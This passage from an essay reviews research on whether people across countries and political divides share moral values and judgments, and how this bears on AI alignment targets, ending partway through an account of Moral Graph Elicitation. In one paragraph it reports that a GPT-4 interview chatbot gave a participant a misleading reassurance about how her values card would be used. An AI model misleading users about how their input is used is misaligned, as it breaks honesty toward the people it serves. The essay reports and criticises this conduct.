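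Inglehart and Welzel wrote that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies", because the typical spread of individuals within a country covers only a tiny part of their map. *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* disputes this for Schwartz's values, on which European countries' averages are close together compared with the spread of individuals within each country. Desmet and colleagues found that only 7.4% of the variation in people's answers to the World Values Survey, on which the map is based, lies between countries, which is also evidence against the general claim. The map makes countries look further apart partly because its axes follow the main ways in which countries differ, so questions on which they agree have little influence on their positions.

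### Countries moving apart

Some of these differences have grown. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Across the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves, national averages moved apart on 27 of those questions.

Six of the seven questions with the strongest trend asked whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide or abortion can be justified. Respondents rate such things from 1 to 10, and the survey's latest wave includes 19 of them (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*). The seventh asked whether obedience is an especially important quality for children to learn. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation of country averages rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia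 and 42% for obedience.

Some countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. The share of Australians who named it as an important quality fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Other countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong between about 2000 and 2020, so the gap between them widened by half. Income per person roughly doubled in both places, so rising wealth does not have the same effect everywhere.

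The main division is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region have become more alike. Changes in which countries took part do not explain the divergence between countries, since it also appears among those that took part repeatedly. But the divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change after that. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, growing in some and shrinking in others.

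*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey on less contentious matters, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies answered questions about 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules about how to behave in particular situations. These norms differ between societies and have become more permissive over time. This shift is not evidence that societies are converging, since they could all be loosening their norms at different speeds, as Canada and Hong Kong did with homosexuality.

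### Abstract goals and contested issues

The common ranking and the growing divergence are compatible because they come from different questions. Schwartz asks how important a goal is in a person's own life. Most of the questions on which countries diverged ask whether an act can be justified, and the answers are closer to positions than to values. Schwartz's ten questions cannot be among the 40, because the survey began in 1981 and he published his theory in 1992. So the divergence is not evidence that the common ranking is weakening, and a ranking with benevolence at the top does not show that countries agree about divorce.

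Hanel and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison because the 86,272 respondents answered both kinds of question. Across all pairs of the 60 countries, the average overlap on each of the 22 variables was between 71% and 90%. The lowest overlaps between any two countries were on moral issues, at 6% for sexual and personal matters and 28% for domestic violence, which Rwandans found more justifiable than Swedes did. No two countries overlapped so little on any of Schwartz's ten values.

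Part of this contrast comes from how the values were measured. The score for sexual and personal matters averages seven questions, which cancels out some of the noise in people's answers. Each of Schwartz's values was measured with only one question, so the answers are noisier, and noise makes groups overlap more. By a rough calculation, the lowest overlap on a single moral question would be 15–20% instead of 6%, which is still very low. People may also share a value but picture different behaviour when they hear its name, as Hanel, Maio and colleagues suggest.

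But countries also disagree about one of the abstract goals, conformity, so the difference between abstract goals and contested issues cannot explain all the disagreement. Schwartz's conformity value includes obedience, and the importance of obedience as a quality for children is among the questions on which countries diverged most. The African samples also ranked conformity first, and it is the one value for which Fischer and Schwartz found signs of a shared national culture. So countries differ over how much weight to give obedience against independence, as well as over issues such as abortion and divorce.

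A company building a chatbot for worldwide use could reasonably expect people to agree that it should be helpful and honest, since both qualities belong to benevolence. There would be less agreement about whether it should encourage a girl to follow her elders or to decide for herself, because the priority people give to each differs between countries and, at least in Europe, between people in the same country.

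## Do people in different societies make the same moral judgments?

Ranking benevolence above power does not settle what people think of a son who hides his father's theft. Researchers have studied judgments like this by reading ethnographies, posting dilemmas online and telling short stories to villagers. Their results can seem to conflict, partly because a "universal" morality can mean three things:

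- **Shared considerations:** people everywhere count the same things for or against an act, such as that it is a theft or that it helps a relative.
- **Shared weights:** they also agree on how much each consideration matters.
- **Shared verdicts:** they reach the same conclusion about a particular act.

The philosopher David Wong gives an example of a difference in moral judgment in a comment on *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). Confucius held that a son should not hand his father over to the authorities for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. If each man gives justice a positive weight j and family loyalty a positive weight f, reporting the father scores j − f, because it serves justice but betrays the family. Each man's verdict then depends on which of his two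 weights is larger. They would presumably agree that the son should not steal from his father, because that would violate both justice and loyalty.

### Seven behaviours that people call good

Curry and colleagues argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They take these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice depends on what others do. For example, two people who want the same land can avoid a fight if the weaker one defers, if they divide it, or if both respect the claim of whoever had it first. Curry and colleagues therefore predict that people will praise deference, fair division and respect for property. They predict the same for helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and bravery, and expect that no society will consider any of the seven morally bad.

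Curry and colleagues tested this using a large archive of ethnographies and a sample of 60 societies chosen to represent all regions of the world. Two members of the team read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two considered relevant. Agreement beyond chance was moderate overall, at 0.58 out of 1. It was only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, mainly because the third coder had included sharing in general. The three coders resolved their differences by discussion.

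Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described them as respecting property.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used word-counting software to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words for each behaviour, such as "clan" and "cousinly" for family, and measured how often those words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to estimate which word counts indicated that a moral value was present.

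| Behaviour | Positive paragraphs, hand-coded | Share of 60 societies, hand-coded | Share of the same 60, word counts | Share of 196 others, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word counts add generosity) | 101 | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% | 92% | 81% |
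| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The word counts are weaker evidence than the number of societies suggests. They matched the hand coding in about 80% of paragraphs, but most paragraphs were not about the behaviour being checked, so even with a modest error rate the software wrongly flagged many of them. Of the 579 paragraphs it flagged as about family values, only 110 were. The software also cannot distinguish a paragraph that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. So the evidence that people call these behaviours good still comes from the 60 societies.

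That evidence is strong for some behaviours and weak for others. Ethnographers recorded a moral view of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, and it was favourable in all 54. They recorded a moral view of dividing disputed resources in only nine, and none of the nine condemned it. Even if 28% of all societies did condemn it, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in twenty. The coding rules also favoured positive results, because a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval.

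The categories are also broad. Reciprocity includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. A society that demands revenge and one that urges forgiveness could therefore both count as valuing reciprocity, even though they would give an injured person opposite advice.

Above all, we can't infer much about a behaviour's priority from the fact that people call it good. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only whether a moral value was present, and could not measure how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. Their impression was that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that some societies insisted on revenge while others put group solidarity first. In the earlier notation, they have good evidence that j and f are positive in many places, but none about which is larger.

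Alfano and colleagues found passages that look like counter-examples. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Pashtun adults admire daring theft by young men and encourage children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues think the seven values compete in these cases, with courage outweighing property in the case of theft. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since one could explain almost any condemned act of cooperation by finding another value it offends.

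The seven behaviours may also leave out much of morality. In another comment on the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom gives the examples of rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he suspects that punching a stranger in the face is considered wrong everywhere. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by whether it is cooperative, so they condemn battery but approve of punishment and self-defence. They concede that nobody yet understands sexual morality well. This gap is important here because countries differ most on sexual and personal matters in the World Values Survey.

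### Whom should the car spare?

Unlike ethnographies, which describe what a society approves of, dilemmas make people choose. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), visitors to a website chose which of two groups a driverless car should kill when it could not stop. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

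Awad and colleagues measured each preference by how much more often people spared characters with a feature than characters without it. If people spared the younger group 60% of the time and the older group 40%, the preference for youth was 20 percentage points. Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These appeared in nearly every country but varied in strength. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. People in countries with more economic inequality also gave more weight to social status.

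A mild average preference can result from two groups with opposite preferences. Visitors also had no way to say that a feature should not count, so a person who thinks fitness is irrelevant still had to choose between the runner and the overweight pedestrian.

In 2020 Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first version, a person diverts the trolley onto a side track where one worker stands. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, and the worker's body stops the trolley. In the third, the person pushes a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People in every country found the first sacrifice the most acceptable and the push the least acceptable.

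Approval varied a lot between countries. It was lower where people find it hard to leave their existing relationships and form new ones, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person seem like a safe friend. Countries can therefore rank the three cases in the same order and still reach different verdicts. If 60% of people in one country and 30% in another approve of the push, the majorities in the two countries disagree about it, even if both consider it the worst of the three.

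Both datasets consist of volunteers who came across the dilemmas online. Moral Machine visitors who described themselves were mostly young, male and university-educated. As with Schwartz's samples of students and teachers, this may inflate agreement between countries. Differences between countries are also uncertain, because internet users may be typical of the population in one country and an elite in another. Millions of answers reduce random error but not this bias. *Small-scale utilitarianism* eases the concern a little by reporting high acceptance among horticulturalists in Nicaragua of sacrificing one person to save several, so this willingness is not limited to people who seek out puzzles online.

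The bias carries over to AI when researchers use these averages as alignment targets. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adjusting language models towards the crash preferences of 20 countries without retraining them. The method has a model answer as four imagined residents of a country, three of them from different age groups, and moves the model's answer towards their average. It reduced the gap between model and country by 10–24% for six of the seven models tested and by 3% for the smallest. But a model that matched the target perfectly would match the average volunteer, who may not be typical of the country.

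### Do intentions matter everywhere?

Many psychologists assumed that people everywhere judge an act partly by why the person did it, but nearly all the evidence came from large industrial societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested the assumption in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa.

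Each of 322 participants heard four short stories, in which someone hits another person, poisons a village well, takes a bag or breaks a food taboo. The versions differed in whether the person acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and how it would affect their reputation.

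Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of drawing a judgment one step harsher on the five-point scale. The effect was largest in the two Western societies and was not statistically significant among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food taboo. Theft also produced the most variation between societies.

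This does not prove that intentions carry no weight in some places. With about 32 people per society, a real but small effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber also doubts that people understood the questions in the same way. Yasawans judged every act about equally mildly, whether or not it was deliberate, and he suggests they may have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story was between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another and find stealing from outsiders more acceptable. Barrett replied that different interpretations might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation.

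Evidence from Madagascar suggests that people can understand the role of intention and still set it aside. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect catastrophe to follow incest even when the couple did not know they were related. They expect innocent people to suffer and the whole community to have to repair the damage. Yet they understand the role of intention in other wrongs, and even in incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that they are considering both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere, including in the West, judge others by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts.

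People can also share a way of judging that leads them to different verdicts. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approves of it. If people everywhere defer to local leaders and those leaders disagree, their followers will disagree too.

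### Left and right

Political opponents within a country might differ in the same ways as distant societies. The best-known account of these differences is moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. It holds that people judge right and wrong mainly by fast intuition and find reasons afterwards. According to the theory, these intuitions have five evolved foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which concerns purity and degradation). It holds that everyone is born receptive to all five, but upbringing and culture affect how much weight each one gets.

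Researchers usually measure the weights with a questionnaire in which people rate how relevant various concerns are to their moral thinking, such as "whether or not someone was harmed", and how far they agree with statements such as "respect for authority is something all children need to learn". In the United States and elsewhere, liberals give priority to care and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to all five foundations. Haidt and a colleague concluded that conservatives have moral concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". Countries differ too. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* describes a revised questionnaire given to 3,902 people in 19 nations, in which purity varied most with culture.

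The theory is hard to test with a questionnaire of this kind. If people's judgments come from intuitions they cannot observe, they may not know which principles they rely on, and may instead name the ones that best support their politics. They may also imagine different cases. When asked about a lack of respect for authority, one person may think of a child being rude to a parent and another of a soldier refusing to obey an order.

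Political scientists tried to avoid these problems in a survey experiment in February 2022, with representative samples of 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons. They showed each participant six random pairs from a set of 74 short descriptions of everyday wrongs, each of which violated one foundation. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Participants chose the worse act or said the two were about the same. In April 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 2,321 Americans compared pairs of statements from the questionnaire in the same way. Because the two experiments used the same method on different material, the contrast between them cannot come from the difference between rating and choosing.

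The researchers turned these choices into a severity score for each act, using much the same formula as a reward model. They estimated separate scores for each political group and correlated them:

| Groups compared | Concrete wrongs, UK | Concrete wrongs, US | Abstract statements, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

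Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's voters in 2020 also judged the wrongs similarly, with a correlation of 0.95. All political groups considered violations of care, fairness and sanctity worse on average than violations of loyalty or authority. Liberals who say that purity is irrelevant to morality still objected to degrading but harmless acts. The political differences that the theory predicts appeared for care, authority and loyalty, but they were small compared with the differences in severity between wrongs.

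Left and right look much further apart when people describe their moral code than when they compare specific wrongs, but the correlations exaggerate this contrast. Suppose each group's score for an item is the sum of a part that both groups share, with variance S, and a part of its own, with variance D. The correlation between the groups is then S/(S + D). If D is 1, the correlation is 0.37 when S is 0.59 and 0.91 when S is 10. A list that runs from minor lapses to appalling acts will therefore produce a high correlation even if the groups disagree just as much about each item. The wrongs varied far more in severity than the abstract statements varied in importance.

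This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between liberals and conservatives was also smaller for concrete wrongs on four of the five foundations. On loyalty, it was about the same. An earlier study used similar descriptions and found a strong link between political views and judgments of sanctity violations. But it had only 416 participants, who were all aged 18 to 40 and were not a representative sample, and they rated the acts one at a time.

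The larger limitation is the choice of wrongs. The descriptions deliberately avoid politics and mention no particular social groups. The fairness examples mostly concern people getting more or less than they deserve, so they barely test views on equality, which left and right often dispute. The researchers left out politics because, if liberals and conservatives gave opposite answers about abortion, it would be hard to tell whether their moral intuitions differed or politics had shaped their answers. That is a good reason when testing a theory of intuition, but it means the study shows agreement mostly on matters that opponents were not fighting about. The high correlations are also between group averages, so they do not rule out sharp disagreement within each group.

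These results seem to reverse the pattern between countries, where people agreed more about abstract goals than about acts such as abortion and divorce. Agreement probably depends less on how abstract a question is than on whether it has become part of a political or religious dispute. Americans can tell which side usually endorses an abstract statement about obedience in children or the purpose of laws, but they don't associate either side with a view on a specific act such as leaving a dog in the rain.

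This partly supports the Meaning Alignment Institute's view that ideology makes people look more divided than they are, but it also suggests that ideology affects how people state their values as well as their positions. People may therefore disagree more when a developer asks them to choose between principles, such as respecting authority and preventing harm, than when they compare two specific chatbot replies. Disagreement is more likely to shrink in this way for replies about a neglected dog than for replies about abortion, where people disagree about the specific case itself.

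## Do people underestimate how much they agree?

People on the left and right judge neglecting a dog in much the same way, but they may not know that they agree. To test this, researchers ask people whether they hold a view and what percentage of others they think hold it. The perception gap is the true percentage minus the average estimate. If 70% of a group support something and people guess 45% on average, the gap is 25 percentage points.

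Researchers call it false polarisation when people overestimate how extreme their political opponents are, and pluralistic ignorance when people underestimate how many others in their own group share the majority view. Mistaken beliefs about other people are common. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers, mostly from economics, covering 434 beliefs about other people. Guesses counted as correct if they fell within half a standard deviation of the truth, but even so, only a fifth of the beliefs had a majority of correct guesses.

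### Values, parties and the climate

Much of this research is about positions, facts or behaviour, but *Perceptions Matter* (Crompton, 2016) reports a survey about values. The survey was by the Common Cause Foundation, a British non-profit that wants institutions to encourage "compassionate" values such as equality and helpfulness. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK completed Schwartz's portrait questionnaire for themselves, and then again for "a typical British person". The researchers scored each set of answers as the average rating of compassionate values minus the average rating of "selfish" ones, such as wealth and status.

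When asked about their own values, 74% of people put compassionate values first. But 77% thought a typical British person was more selfish and less compassionate than people's own answers implied. In Greater Manchester, the equivalent figures were 85% and 75%, according to Crompton (2017) in *The UK election*.

This gap is real only if people describe themselves honestly. If everyone flattered themselves by the same amount, the survey would find a gap even if they all judged their neighbours' values correctly. Crompton found that people more inclined to present themselves well did not report more compassionate values. But that test, like Schwartz and Bardi's, could not detect exaggeration shared by everyone. Bursztyn and Yang warn that on topics where some answers carry a stigma, what people say about others may be more accurate than what they say about themselves.

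*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) is the best-known study of false polarisation. Its authors wrote it for More in Common, an organisation that works to reduce political division, and surveyed 2,100 Americans in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats said whether they agreed with one set of seven statements, and Republicans did the same with another set. Members of each party then estimated how many of their opponents agreed with the opponents' set, and independents made both estimates. On average, partisans thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did. The table shows half of the 14 statements.

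| Mainstream view | Party | True share | Opponents' guess | Independents' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properly controlled immigration can be good | Republicans | 85% | 52% | 65% |
| Racism still exists in America | Republicans | 79% | 51% | 56% |
| Donald Trump is a flawed person | Republicans | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Most police are not bad people | Democrats | 85% | 48% | 54% |
| Borders should not be completely open | Democrats | 71% | 38% | 48% |
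| Law-abiding citizens should have a right to firearms | Democrats | 68% | 44% | 50% |
| America should not be a socialist country | Democrats | 62% | 37% | 46% |

Some of these statements are easy to accept. A Republican who wanted to stop nearly all immigration could still agree that "properly controlled" immigration can be good. More in Common acknowledges that different statements would probably have produced different gaps, and says it counted a view as extreme if the other party would call it extreme. Each party answered only its own set of statements, so the survey measures how well people know their opponents' views, not how far the two parties agree.

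*Leavers and Remainers After Brexit* (Hanel and Wolf, 2020) compared people who had voted to leave the European Union with people who had voted to remain, using three British samples with 1,809 people in total. The two groups' answers to questions about Schwartz's values, psychological needs, civic engagement and other matters overlapped by about 90% on average. The overlap was above 50% even for prejudice against immigrants and national identity. In a second study, some people saw the results as overlapping curves and others saw the same results as bar charts of the averages. Those who saw the curves understood the findings more accurately and thought the two groups got on better.

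The largest study of a perception gap, by Andre and colleagues (2024), asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Of those asked, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would, according to Our World in Data. People underestimated the figure in every country. Delegates to the UN Environment Assembly underestimated support among the world's population about as badly, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*, so expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that someone knows what the public thinks about it.

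### Guesses drawn towards the middle

These gaps might arise even if people have no false beliefs specifically about others. Someone who is unsure of a percentage tends to guess near the middle of the scale. If people's guesses fall halfway between the truth and 50%, they will guess 65% when the truth is 80%, and 30% when the truth is 10%. A researcher who asks only about popular views would then always find that people underestimate agreement.

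In experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, participants underestimated support for popular climate policies and overestimated it for unpopular ones, Milligan (2026) reports in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. In one survey, 37% said they would donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, slightly more than the 34% participants guessed. But when given the chance, only 4% donated, far fewer than the 23% participants guessed.

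The American results show signs of the same pull. Across the 14 statements, the true figures ranged from 46% to 85%, but partisans' average guesses ranged only from 37% to 54%. There was almost no gap for the two statements that just under half of Republicans accepted. Always guessing 50% would have produced an average gap of 16 points for Republicans' views, smaller than Democrats' actual gap of 19, and 21 points for Democrats' views, smaller than Republicans' actual gap of 27. Yudkin and colleagues found that the least politically engaged Americans were the most accurate, and took this as evidence that people aren't just bad at estimating. But uninformed people who stay near 50% would also look accurate on these questions.

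Still, caution cannot explain all of these errors. It should pull a guess towards 50% but not past it, yet on nine of the 12 statements where most of a party held the mainstream view, opponents' average guess was below half. A pull towards some other single number would not explain the errors either. Republicans guessed that 62% of Democrats wanted completely open borders, when 29% did, and that 44% supported a right to firearms, when 68% did. Both errors fit the stereotype of a Democrat. In the climate survey, people underestimated the share of the population willing to pay even in the 11 countries where that share was no more than half. A pull towards 50% would have made them guess too high.

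In the studies Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, people were no more accurate when the truth lay near the middle of the scale, or when researchers paid them for accuracy. Errors also tended to fall on one side of the truth, and this imbalance had little to do with how far the truth was from the middle. Random mistakes would not produce that pattern. However, the review combines beliefs about things as different as incomes and political opinions, so its overall results could mask a pull towards the middle on questions about opinion.

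Both explanations are probably right. People do hold false stereotypes, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of them. Independents' guesses were off by 13 points for Republicans and 20 for Democrats, so belonging to the opposing party added only six or seven points. The rest must come from cautious guessing, stereotypes that independents also hold, and the choice of statements.

### Why people misjudge one another

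Extreme views are memorable because they distinguish one group from another. Few Republicans want open borders, so people can come to see the minority of Democrats who do as typical of their party. Bursztyn and Yang list such stereotyping among the possible causes of misperceptions about others, but say that most existing studies cannot separate it from the others.

News and social media may make the problem worse by giving more attention to such people. Americans who followed the news "most of the time" were almost three times as inaccurate about their opponents as those who followed it "only now and then", and people who posted about politics on social media were also less accurate. People with strong views may both follow more news and think worse of the other side, so this doesn't show that news misleads people. More educated Democrats were also less accurate, though more educated Republicans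 were not. Yudkin and colleagues suggest this may be because educated Democrats have fewer friends who disagree with them.

A majority can also go unnoticed because its members keep quiet. Crompton cites research in which people gave self-interested reasons for their good deeds because they found this more comfortable than admitting to compassion. One person interviewed after the British survey expected others to treat anyone who spoke up for the environment as a hippie. If many people hide their concern, each will hear mostly selfish talk and conclude that the others are selfish. Beliefs about public opinion can also lag behind changes in it, especially when laws and institutions have not yet changed to match.

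Finally, people may infer other people's values from their positions. Someone who hears a neighbour oppose a welfare programme may conclude that he doesn't care about the poor, but he may think the programme harms them. The Meaning Alignment Institute has this mistake in mind when it blames slogans for apparent disagreement. The American survey offers indirect support, since people with larger perception gaps were more likely to call their opponents hateful or brainwashed. But dislike could equally come first and lead people to believe the worst about their opponents' positions.

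### When people overestimate agreement

People also overestimate how much others agree with them. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) defines the false consensus effect as overestimating how common one's own view is. Its usual sign is that people who hold a view think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. In one study that Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, whether students donated to a charitable fund correlated at 0.38 with how many other students they thought had donated.

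This correlation can be rational, because a person's own view is some evidence of what similar people think. It may also arise because people adopt views they believe to be popular. But the correlation reverses for opponents, whom people tend to assume are unlike them. The same person can therefore expect too much agreement from allies and too little from opponents.

False consensus can occur alongside pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 70% of a town support a new park. Supporters guess that 60% are in favour, and opponents guess 40%. Everyone underestimates support, and the average guess is 54%, which is 16 points too low. Yet the opponents believe 60% of the town is on their side, when only 30% is. Supporters would be reassured to learn the true figure, but opponents would be disappointed.

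### Telling people the true figures

When people are too pessimistic about one another, telling them the truth usually changes what they believe about others. In all but one of the studies that Bursztyn and Yang compared, the treatment moved beliefs in the intended direction. In about 40% of the studies that measured progress towards the truth, it closed at least half of the gap between people's beliefs and the truth.

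Behaviour changes less. Bursztyn and Yang measured it with a persuasion rate, the share of people who could have changed their behaviour and did. For example, if 20% of uninformed people sign a petition and 28% of informed people do, the information has persuaded 8 of the 80 in every hundred who would not otherwise have signed, a rate of 10%. Only about a third of the studies found rates above 10%, and nearly all of these measured behaviour, or sometimes intentions, immediately after giving people the information. One study of beliefs about immigrants found a rate of 23% straight away, while a study of Italian voters found 0.4% after more than a week. This doesn't prove that effects fade, because the topics differ too much and very few studies followed the same people over both periods.

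Bursztyn and Yang suggest that correcting a false belief may also not change the underlying attitude. Someone who dislikes immigrants and learns that they commit fewer crimes than he thought may decide instead that they take people's jobs.

In an experiment with 32,059 American partisans, researchers tested 25 ways of reducing hostility and anti-democratic attitudes. Ten significantly reduced anti-democratic attitudes or support for political violence, and five of those corrected false beliefs about the other party. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such corrections also reduced support for undemocratic practices among 534 state legislators.

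But in ordinary life, people who hear a reassuring figure about the other party also hear claims that contradict it. When Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, added such contradictory claims, corrections had no effect. A later analysis of 67 statistical tests from earlier studies found only weak evidence that corrections work. New experiments in the same study, with 2,846 Americans, found no consistent effect on hostility, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices.

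The climate results are similar. Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income. According to Milligan, these participants became more willing to donate, but the information had no clear effect on actual donations. A German study also found that accurate information could correct people's beliefs about others without much changing their own beliefs or intentions (University of Exeter, *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support*).

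Statistics may be a weak way to change minds. Bursztyn and Yang found that stories, training and personal experience tended to have larger effects, though only six studies used them. Reading about opponents' reasons might have a similar effect, and participants in the Meaning Alignment Institute's study reported gaining respect for one another. A chatbot that only told users how many of their opponents share a concern would probably make users' beliefs about them more accurate, but there is little reason to expect it to make users much friendlier toward them or more willing to compromise.

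## Does interviewing people about their reasons reveal shared values?

A survey can show that opponents rate the same values highly, but only values the researchers chose to list. In an interview, people give their own reasons, and the interviewer can ask why they believe a slogan. The most developed attempt to use such interviews for AI alignment is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues tried on 500 Americans. A chatbot first interviews people one at a time about what matters to them. Participants then judge which of these values are wiser, and an algorithm combines their judgments into an alignment target.

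### From a slogan to a values card

Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One was the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refused to do his homework and spent all his time at the computer. The third was about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People usually answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot could follow up by asking what good thing a rule protects, what the person paid attention to when they made a similar choice, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

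The questions are about attention because Klingefjord and colleagues treat a value as a set of things a person looks out for when choosing, excluding those that matter only as a means to something else. A values card lists these things under a title and a short summary.

This format can reveal when people use the same word for different values. In one example, three different cards could all be called "honesty". One person pays attention to limits in the evidence behind a claim, another to wording that a listener might misread, and the third to a bodily sense of whether the words seem true.

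The paper includes a full interview about abortion. A woman first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological first answer to the abortion question. When the chatbot asked about a decision she had made by these values, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Looking back, she noticed her fear, other people's feelings and her failure to think through the outcome. She added that the Bible gives guidance in almost any circumstance.

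The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to look for situations where the user's beliefs guide their decisions, actions that fit those beliefs, feelings of loyalty and blessing, and the consequences of not adhering. The woman agreed to it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users, and asked whether it suited her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted the card.

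The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, since the project aimed at one model for everyone and her card went into the common graph. The card mentions neither her condition nor the fetus. In her first message she called life sacred, which seems to be a value even by the paper's own definition, because she wants to honour it for its own sake. The chatbot acknowledged this in its first reply but then asked about her personal history, and the point had dropped out by the end. So the interview found something she cares about but lost the value that most clearly separates her from people who would support an abortion. One transcript cannot show how often this happens, though the authors chose it to illustrate the method.

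### From cards to a moral graph

The second half of the process turns the cards into a moral graph, a network in which each link records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. It has five steps:

1. Software compares each new card with the existing ones and merges cards that tell the reader to look for the same things.
2. GPT-4 picks pairs in which one value could be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about a fictional person who moves from the first to the second.
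3. Each participant reads three stories on themes close to their own card, and says whether the person in each became wiser.
4. If most voters say yes and few think the move goes the wrong way, the pair becomes a link.
5. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, ranks the cards.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in some context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. The stories imply this meaning, but voters may not have used it.

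A graph with three cards shows what PageRank adds. "Religious Adherence" ended up in a part of the graph where the top card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which asks ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Another successful card on abortion was "Informed Autonomy". Suppose that participants judged personal growth wiser than adherence, and autonomy wiser than personal growth. (These two links are invented for the example.)

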